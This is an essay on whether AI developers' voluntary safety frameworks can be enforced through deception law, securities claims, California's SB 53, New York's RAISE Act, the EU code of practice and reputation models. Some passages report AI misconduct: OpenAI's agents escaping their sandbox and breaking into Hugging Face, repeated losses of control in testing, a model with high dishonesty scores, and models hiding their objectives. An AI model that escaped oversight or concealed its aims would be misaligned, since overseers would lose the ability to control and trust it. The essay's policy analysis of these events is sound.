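A plaintiff without a contract may still be able to claim that the developer misled people. These claims depend heavily on whether the developer misstated what it was doing or announced an intention it later gave up.

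Suppose a developer writes that, before release, it tests whether each model can help someone with biological weapons. If it had already released a model without that test, its records will show that the statement was false when it was published. Now suppose the developer writes that it will pause if a model becomes too dangerous, and three years later a model does, but the developer doesn't pause. The plaintiff has to prove that the developer never meant to pause. The failure to pause is weak evidence of that, because people often abandon plans they made sincerely.

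A statement of intention can also be false. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to improve their buildings and expand the business, when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. The English Court of Appeal held them liable. Lord Justice Bowen said that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. A state of mind is much harder to prove, though, unless someone wrote it down.

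A California case about recruitment shows what such evidence might look like. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), a company persuaded Andrew Lazar to leave a job in New York with assurances about job security and its own financial health. Lazar alleged that the company was doing badly and already planning a reorganisation that would eliminate his new job. The California Supreme Court allowed the fraud claim to proceed.

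Anyone who joined Anthropic in 2025 because of its promise to pause could claim to have been misled, since staff were already discussing a replacement. But those discussions don't show that the company had decided to make the change, and they were open to much of the staff, which does not look like an attempt at concealment. The claim would be much stronger if a recruiter had known the change was likely and told a candidate that the commitment was permanent.

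The main American laws on misleading statements differ in who can use them and what they require:

| Law | Who can sue | Must the company have known? | Loss the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission | No | None for deception |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors and private claimants | No | Money or property, for private claimants |
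| Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act | Businesses with a commercial interest at stake | No | Sales or reputation |
| Rule 10b-5 on securities fraud | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes, or it must have been reckless | A loss caused by the falsehood, for investors |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Buyers of shares sold under a misleading registration statement | No, for the company itself | A fall in the value of the shares |

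### Nike's factories and the public

In the 1990s, journalists and activists reported abuses in Asian factories that made Nike shoes. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities that the workers were well treated and fairly paid. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the state's consumer laws, claiming that these statements were false. He did not allege any personal loss, because the law at the time let anyone sue on behalf of the public.

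In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that Nike's statements were commercial speech, because the company had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included buyers. The state can punish commercial speech if it is misleading. Nike had argued that the First Amendment protected the statements as its side of a political debate. The court did not decide whether the claims were true. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without a ruling, and in 2003 Nike settled for $1.5 million, to be spent on factory monitoring and programmes for workers.

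A framework also contains factual claims about a company's own operations. If sued over them, the developer would argue that it wrote the document for policymakers and researchers, and that the threshold for dangerous AI is a matter of public debate. This defense is stronger for a passage about what the whole industry should do than for a statement that certain safeguards are in place, particularly if the sales team repeats that statement to customers.

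Kasky could not bring the same case today. In 2004 California voters restricted private claims to people who have lost money or property because of the violation. Customers can still meet that test. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers of locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." could sue over foreign parts because they said they would not otherwise have bought the locks. A subscriber who paid more for one chatbot because its maker claimed better safeguards could make a similar argument. People who bought nothing could not, though they may be most at risk.

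Someone injured in an attack carried out with a model's help could instead sue for negligence, using the framework as evidence that the developer knew of a danger and how to reduce it. Courts generally do not treat a company's breach of its own rules as proof of negligence, because that would punish companies for setting themselves high standards. The plaintiff would also have to show that the safeguard the developer omitted would have prevented the attack.

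### Regulators and rivals

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. The Commission need not prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. It also presumes that express claims matter to consumers. These rules fit a published framework much better than contract law does, because they don't require a promisee.

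The Commission has long applied section 5 to privacy policies, which companies also write for themselves. In one case, Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. According to the Commission's 2004 complaint, it rented the information to marketers anyway, then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to data it had collected under the old one. The Commission called the original promise deceptive and the retroactive change unfair, and Gateway settled.

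A developer that ignored its framework while still publishing it would be in a similar position to Gateway before it changed its terms. But Gateway's customers had already handed over their data by then. A developer that weakens its safeguards for future models takes nothing back from past customers, so a change with proper notice would be hard to call unfair.

Private citizens cannot sue under section 5, so enforcement depends on whether the Commission chooses to act. Since the US Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Commission has had much less power to recover money in a first case against a company. It usually obtains an order to stop, and a company that violates the order faces penalties. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 to settle privacy charges, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. State attorneys general can bring similar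 cases under their states' consumer laws.

A rival developer could sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising. It would have to show that a competitor made a false factual claim in its marketing, and that the rival lost sales or suffered damage to its reputation as a result. "Our model passed this test" could qualify, but "we take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. If a careless competitor undermined a rival's precautions, the law would not compensate the rival for that. A rival that sued would also have to show its own safety records to the competitor's lawyers.

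### Investors and the code of conduct at Hewlett-Packard

Investors can use the share price to measure their loss, which most other claimants cannot do. Under Rule 10b-5, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

*Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017) shows why it is hard to base such a claim on a safety policy. Hewlett-Packard had published a code of ethics and promoted it after an earlier scandal. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an investigation found that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports to hide a personal relationship with a contractor. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued, arguing that the code had misled investors about how the company's leaders behaved. The Ninth Circuit upheld the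 dismissal of the case. It reasoned that a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational" because it describes how people should behave and does not guarantee that they will, and that otherwise every breach of a company's code could become securities fraud.

Many sentences in a framework are more specific than a code of ethics, and lawsuits over specific statements about safety can succeed. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, investors accused BP of giving the impression that its safety management system covered rigs like that one, when it did not. A federal judge in Texas allowed that claim to go forward. The case differed from Hewlett-Packard's because BP had described where a system was already in use, rather than setting out a standard of behaviour.

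Developers often phrase safety judgements as opinions, as OpenAI did when it wrote "we believe" about Astra's safeguards. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case under section 11, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis. The Court's example was a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that said it believed its safeguards were sufficient without having tested them would be in the same position.

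### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public makes section 11 relevant, under which a company is liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement even if it acted honestly. The statutory protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, although judges still give weight to clear warnings. Liability begins only once the registration takes effect. Anthropic's had not yet taken effect as of *S-1/A-3*, the third amendment, dated 17 November 2026, which concerned an offering of 825 million shares.

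Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because models had become better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity*). An investor who read these warnings could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised to have safeguards ready in time.

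A warning can mislead if the event it describes has already happened. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over that warning. Companies therefore have a strong reason to keep their risk factors up to date. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Eight days later Anthropic amended the text again to say that it had met the threshold.

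The day before that second change, Anthropic published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the expected course of the company's research. An investor alleging a contradiction would therefore probably lose.

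Anthropic has become more cautious in how it describes the policy itself. In 2025 it called the policy "a public commitment", but it now uses the term "voluntary framework", which makes clear to investors and everyone else that the company is free to change it. In the filing, Anthropic links the prospect of slower growth mainly to rules that would bind the whole industry. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes its warning that the regulation it advocates could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is sensible drafting for a lawyer trying to avoid shareholder claims. A company that told investors it would certainly pause would give them grounds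 to sue if it did not, and others might sue over lost revenue if it paused after suggesting that it would not.

Shareholders will also have a claim that does not depend on a false statement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce this balance if together they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The people the company is meant to benefit cannot bring this claim unless they buy shares. The law also protects directors if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgement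 could have approved. A board that weakened a safety policy after reading a careful memo about competitors would almost certainly meet that standard.

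## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue the largest developers for failing to follow their own frameworks. This claim is more direct than a deception case, in which a regulator has to show that a developer misled people. It rests on the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. New York has enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union achieves much the same result through a code of practice. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third American state with a law of this kind.

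These laws partly make up for the lack of a counterparty in voluntary frameworks. If a developer breaks its promise, the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. But unlike the other party to a contract, the attorney general cannot refuse a change to the promise.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A model trained with fewer operations falls outside the law, however capable it is. The developer of a frontier model needs a framework only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027 on whether to update these definitions.

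Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send a separate summary about internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain this separate summary under the state's public records law.

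Under SB 53, a company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue. A company accused of a misleading statement can defend itself by showing that it spoke in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time. The law provides no such defence for breaking the framework.

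SB 53 gives the state weaker means of checking whether a developer has complied. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of a 2025 draft describes a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030. The enacted version only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties. The attorney general therefore depends on published documents, subpoenas and employees. The law protects staff responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation, including a breach of the framework. This protection may be the law's best tool for verification, since an employee can know that the company skipped a test when no outsider could.

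### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite it, and the amended version follows SB 53 closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

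The EU holds developers to their frameworks less directly. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this, which includes writing a safety framework and following it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still satisfy the act by other means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. If a signatory broke its framework, the European Commission could fine it only for breaching the act, with the broken framework as evidence.

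| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | The same | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed to be those above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | The framework, and a risk summary with each new frontier model | Much the same | A summary of the framework where needed; the full text goes to the EU's AI Office |
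| Must they follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the code |
| What a revision requires | New text and a justification, published within 30 days | The same | A changelog, and notice to the AI Office within five business days |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
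| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |

The maximum penalties differ greatly. In spring 2026, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year. A company of that size would earn California's maximum penalty for one violation in about 26 minutes, while the European maximum would be $600 million. But California does not define what counts as a single violation, and a court that counted each day or each model separately could reach a much larger total.

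The code also requires more of a framework than the American laws do. For each systemic risk, a signatory has to define measurable levels, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. This is similar to Anthropic's 2023 promise, later withdrawn, to define the next level in advance. California requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, but that process could rely almost entirely on the developer's own judgement.

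### Explaining a revision

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification. The act does not define "material". The deadline is also long enough for a company to change a rule, release a model under the new version, and only then tell the public. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached the Critical level. Anthropic's amendment clause is stricter than the law because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

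Zhu compares this duty with the European one. Signatories to the code must review their frameworks at least every twelve months and include a changelog with each update explaining how and why the text has changed. The European rule is faster and more demanding, but it mainly informs the regulator. Californians are entitled to read the new text and the reasons for it, while Europeans may see only a summary. But the AI Office receives every version from every signatory, so it could measure silent revision across the industry without any new powers.

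Both duties give developers a lot of discretion. A company can justify a revision by saying it updated its thresholds to reflect new research, without revealing which ones it raised. Zhu's figures give no sign that California's rule has made revisions clearer. Among revisions that came with an account of the changes, developers failed to fully announce 60% of the material changes in the three before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to attribute the increase to the law, and one of the later five was by Naver, a Korean company that SB 53 may not cover.

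xAI's revision of 30 June 2026, for which Zhu found no account of any kind, raises a more basic question. If the document is xAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53, the company owed the public a justification by 30 July. Zhu does not accuse xAI of a violation, and xAI may have published an explanation that Zhu missed. But this would be a fairly easy case for an attorney general to investigate, because it turns on whether a document exists.

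### Anthropic's second framework

On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, calls the new framework significantly thinner and says it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI likewise has one document for its legal duties and another for its wider promises.

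This separation may not work. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy. The attorney general could argue that Anthropic has two frameworks and must comply with both. Anthropic could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly identified which document that is. Anthropic's argument is probably stronger, because otherwise a company would take on legal risk whenever it promised more than the minimum. But the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so a false claim in the voluntary policy could still lead to a penalty.

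Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update to the compliance framework, which is slightly more than California requires. The changelog shows three revisions in just over seven months:

- **2 March 2026:** Anthropic revised the tiers for all four of its risk categories.
- **8 June 2026:** It revised the threshold for automated AI research "to better reflect the underlying threat model", and also the one for novel chemical and biological weapons.
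- **24 July 2026:** It revised the automated research threshold again, to match the latest version of its voluntary policy.

Readers cannot tell from these entries whether Anthropic made a threshold easier or harder to reach. Normally they could compare the versions, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier ones from the site that hosts the document. This matters particularly for the automated research threshold, because Anthropic announced in November that it had met the corresponding threshold in its voluntary policy. Outsiders who have only the July version cannot tell whether Anthropic had made the legal threshold harder to reach in the months before that announcement.

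Anthropic may have wanted to avoid confusion by hosting only the current version, and SB 53 does not require companies to keep old versions online. Companies that publish a redacted document must keep the unredacted copy for five years, but that does not help the public. Even so, removing the old versions defeats much of the purpose of a changelog.

When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into a compliance document. Zhu criticises the company for not telling readers where to find them. The move may still have strengthened the commitments, because the attorney general can enforce a legally required framework.

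### Whether the laws reward vague promises

Penalties for breaking clear promises give companies a reason to make vague ones. Gallagher concludes that a system in which companies write their own rules "will converge on the weakest rules".

xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test is a good example. A week after publishing it in August 2025, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. Because xAI had given a number, anyone could see the problem. By June 2026, when SB 53 was in force, xAI had replaced the number with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and a "margin of security", phrases that resemble the language of the European code. A breach of the new promise would be much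 harder to prove.

Microsoft provides more direct evidence, because it seems to have weakened a voluntary promise to match the legal minimum. It used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and explained in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

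Defenders of these laws can answer that without them, a developer could ignore its framework while leaving it online. In the earlier pause example, keeping the promise cost the developer 10 and openly weakening it cost 4. Suppose quietly breaking it would cost 12 if anyone found out, and the chance of that is one in four. The expected cost is then 3, so the developer breaks the promise quietly. If the law adds an expected penalty of 2, the expected cost of a quiet breach rises to 5, so the developer openly weakens the promise instead. The public loses the protection in both cases, but with the law it finds out that the promise has changed.

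When it first writes the promise, however, the developer can also choose a vague version. If that would reduce trust by only 1, the developer can use it to avoid both the breach and the revision. The two arguments are therefore compatible, because a law can make developers more open about existing promises and also more cautious about new ones. If so, frameworks should become less precise with each revision, even as outright breaches become rarer.

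It is too early to see whether this is happening. Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold for AI research a week before California's governor signed SB 53, so a desire for flexibility can explain such changes even without the law. The number of new commitments is also inconclusive. In Zhu's data, the five revisions that came with an account after SB 53 took effect averaged 22 new commitments, compared with 13 for the three before. But Meta added 57, and without Meta the two averages are almost the same.

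*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the best case for California's approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who advised on the report and now works at OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the standards themselves. But developers' expertise is a better reason to let them design their own safeguards than to let them lower their own standards, and legislators can learn little from the frameworks if these become too vague to check.

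### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came about six weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with the law.

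In its defence, OpenAI said the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that was also capable of long-range autonomy, which roughly means working towards a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that capability, but acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for it. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the text was not ambiguous.

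In contract cases, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule, and it is unclear whether a judge would apply the one from contract law. The argument for applying it is strong, because OpenAI wrote the text alone and could have clarified it before the release. If any reasonable interpretation by the developer were enough, a developer could use its own careless drafting as a defence. A judge might still hesitate to penalize a company for misreading a document it wrote before the law existed.

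Gallagher reports a similar dispute with Google. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the earlier evaluations still applied because the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the Midas Project suspects that the update had been running on this newer model all along. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides which changes are substantial.

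The Midas Project cannot take either allegation to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can. Nine months later the attorney general sued OpenAI, but over a different event.

### California's case against OpenAI

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect. The law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a danger to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in property damage. Deception by a model can also count, but only if the model deceives its developer to escape oversight in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t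 cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the attack a mistake.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. He also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of its agents' escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

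The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53, under which a court can impose only a financial penalty. In this case Bonta wants orders that would change how OpenAI operates, repayment of money it obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, however, are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because a breach of another statute can support a claim of unlawful business practice under the older law.

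OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had itself asked California for more regulation in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

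The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. If Bonta's account is right, even an official with a subpoena can struggle to learn what happened inside a developer, and regulators will miss a good deal under a law that depends on the developer's own reports.

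### Whether federal law will displace the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws, either by replacing them with a federal rule or by stopping states from regulating a subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that existing federal law or the Constitution overrides it.

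On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Gallagher notes that its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. Congress had not passed a pre-emption law by 10 November 2026, when Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors were still advising California on how to put SB 53 into practice.

SB 53 does not apply, by its own terms, where federal law pre-empts it. It also allows California to accept reports under an equally strict federal system in place of its own incident reports, so a federal law would not necessarily leave a gap. But if Congress followed the White House's recommendations as written, American developers would again be free to ignore their frameworks as long as they did not deceive anyone. Developers that sell their models in Europe would still have to comply with the AI Act, whose regulator may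 know much more about their frameworks than the American public does.

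## When reputation is enough to keep a promise

Even if Congress overrode the state laws, a developer might keep to its framework because it would lose future business by breaking it. A relational contract is an understanding that people keep for this reason, not because a court would enforce it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, point out that, unlike an ordinary contract, it can depend on things that both parties observe but could not prove to a judge, and on things that are impractical to specify in advance. General Motors and the United Auto Workers had a 1,700-page contract and still relied on informal agreements to cover important gaps.

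A relational contract, an informal agreement that the parties keep to protect their reputations, can cover questions such as whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But it works only if the promisor has enough to lose by breaking the promise.

### Why honest firms need a profit

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm will deliver the quality it promised if no court can make it do so. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers cannot judge quality before they buy. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, all customers hear of it and never again pay that firm for high quality.

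This threat can't keep a firm honest if competition has pushed the price down to cost. Suppose good flour costs the miller 100 to make and poor flour costs 60. At a price of 100, an honest miller earns nothing on future deliveries, so losing them is no punishment, while passing off poor flour as good once brings in 40. At a price of 105, the miller earns 5 on every honest delivery, and a long series of such profits can be worth more than the extra 40 from cheating once. Klein and Leffler compare the extra 5 to "protection money" that customers pay for honesty.

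Reputation gives an AI developer a reason to keep its word only if being trusted brings some benefit, such as more customers, better staff or friendlier regulators. Otherwise, the developer loses nothing by breaking its word.

Klein and Leffler add that a firm can offer a kind of collateral by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as an expensive sign or long contracts with suppliers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Commitments that large make losing customers very dangerous, but they also make a long pause more expensive, because Anthropic would be paying for computers it could not fully use. The collateral therefore supports promises that customers care about much better than it supports a promise to pause.

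### Adding up the future

Let *V* be what being trusted is worth to a developer in each period, and let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the developer puts on the next period compared with the present one. A developer that breaks a promise today and is never trusted again loses *dV* in the next period, *d*²*V* in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to *dV*/(1 − *d*). If *G* is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, the developer keeps it as long as

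*G* ≤ *dV* / (1 − *d*)

In the earlier pause example, the developer saved 10 by dropping the pause and lost 4 in reputation. A *V* of 2 and a *d* of two thirds would produce that loss, and the developer breaks the promise because the gain is larger. If *d* rises to 0.9, the loss becomes 18 and the developer keeps the promise. The switch happens when *d* reaches five sixths, where the loss equals the gain of 10.

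If outsiders notice a breach only half the time, the expected loss falls from 18 to 9, and the promise fails again. Forgiveness also reduces the loss. If everyone notices the breach but trusts the developer again after three periods, the loss is only about 4.9. For the promise to hold at a *d* of 0.9, outsiders would have to withhold their trust for eight periods.

A developer that is patient in the ordinary sense can still have a low *d*. At an interest rate of 5% a year, *d* is about 0.95. If there is also a one in three chance each year that trust will stop mattering, perhaps because a rival has won the market or a new law has replaced the promise, *d* falls to about 0.63.

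Klein and Leffler show that reputation can't hold a firm to a promise of quality if everyone knows when the firm will close. In the last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and customers who expect this refuse to pay for quality. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If people know only that the firm will close some day, the promise can survive.

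In Klein and Leffler's model, all customers share information perfectly. When new customers have not heard about past cheating, or old ones forget it, a firm gains more by cheating. If buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the reputational damage spreads over the whole industry and the guilty firm bears only part of it. This could easily happen after an attack if nobody could identify which AI model the attackers had used. A change to a framework may have less than a one in two chance of being noticed, given that developers fully announced only about a third of the material changes that Zhu counted. People would be much more likely to notice if a company released a model it had publicly promised to hold back.

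### The largest temptation decides

A promisor stands to lose the value of the relationship minus the value of the best alternative. In Baker and colleagues' model, a mediocre alternative can make a good arrangement impossible, because neither side then fears a break enough to keep its promises. A customer who disapproves of a developer but still needs its coding model will keep paying, so that customer's disapproval adds nothing to *V*.

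The threat also has to be strong enough for the worst case. Baker and colleagues consider a buyer who promises a supplier a bonus that depends on results. The supplier can rely on the promise only if the buyer would pay even the largest bonus. A promise to pause is an extreme example, because keeping it may cost nothing for nine years and 10 in the tenth. The average cost is only 1 a year, but when the model reaches the threshold, trust has to be worth at least 10. A developer that kept its promise while its models were far from any threshold has therefore shown little about what it will do when one reaches a threshold.

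Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) studies what happens when only one side knows how costly its effort is. The best arrangement the parties can sustain may then require the same effort whatever the cost, even though this is sometimes wasteful. Under a safety framework, for example, if outsiders excused a developer whenever it said that safeguards were unusually expensive that year, it could say so every year. A rule with no such excuse would sometimes require a precaution that costs more than it is worth, but outsiders could tell whether the developer had followed the rule.

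Another problem is that even a careful miller will occasionally produce a bad sack, and in Klein and Leffler's account customers leave after any bad delivery. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, explains that it is often better for the seller to promise compensation for bad goods, and for customers to leave only if the seller refuses to pay. A careful developer can also suffer an incident, and outsiders may be unable to tell bad luck from negligence. If the developer has promised to suspend the model, publish its records and pay for the damage after an incident, they can at least see whether it does so.

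MacLeod also argues that clear terms are useful even if no court will ever read them, because people can tell from them when they are entitled to end a relationship. xAI's old limit on dishonest answers served this purpose well, but its clarity did not guarantee that anyone would punish the company when its coding model exceeded the limit.

### A race in which developers can make promises

Competition can weaken a promise through every term in the formula. Being first makes *G* larger, a customer with no safer alternative makes *V* smaller, and a belief that someone will soon win makes *d* smaller. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Someone who believes this will expect to lose a great deal by stopping.

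*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) mathematically models a race in which two developers need about 100 steps to reach a large prize. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs something and moves it one step forward, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it further. A developer that wins by working unsafely risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

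If unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on how the chance of disaster compares with two thresholds, 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these are 33% and 78%. If the chance of disaster is above 78%, developers work safely without any rules. If it is below 33%, they work unsafely and earn more as a group by doing so. Between the two thresholds, they work unsafely even though they would earn more as a group by working safely.

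Han and colleagues then let the two developers promise each other to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it, much like Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors if all of them are careful. If one developer breaks the promise, the other can punish it by slowing it down, but doing so also slows the punisher. A developer that never promised faces no punishment.

When punishment is effective and does the punisher little harm, these promises make safe work much more common where the risk is moderate, without preventing fast work where it is low. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers make the promise and break it. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing.

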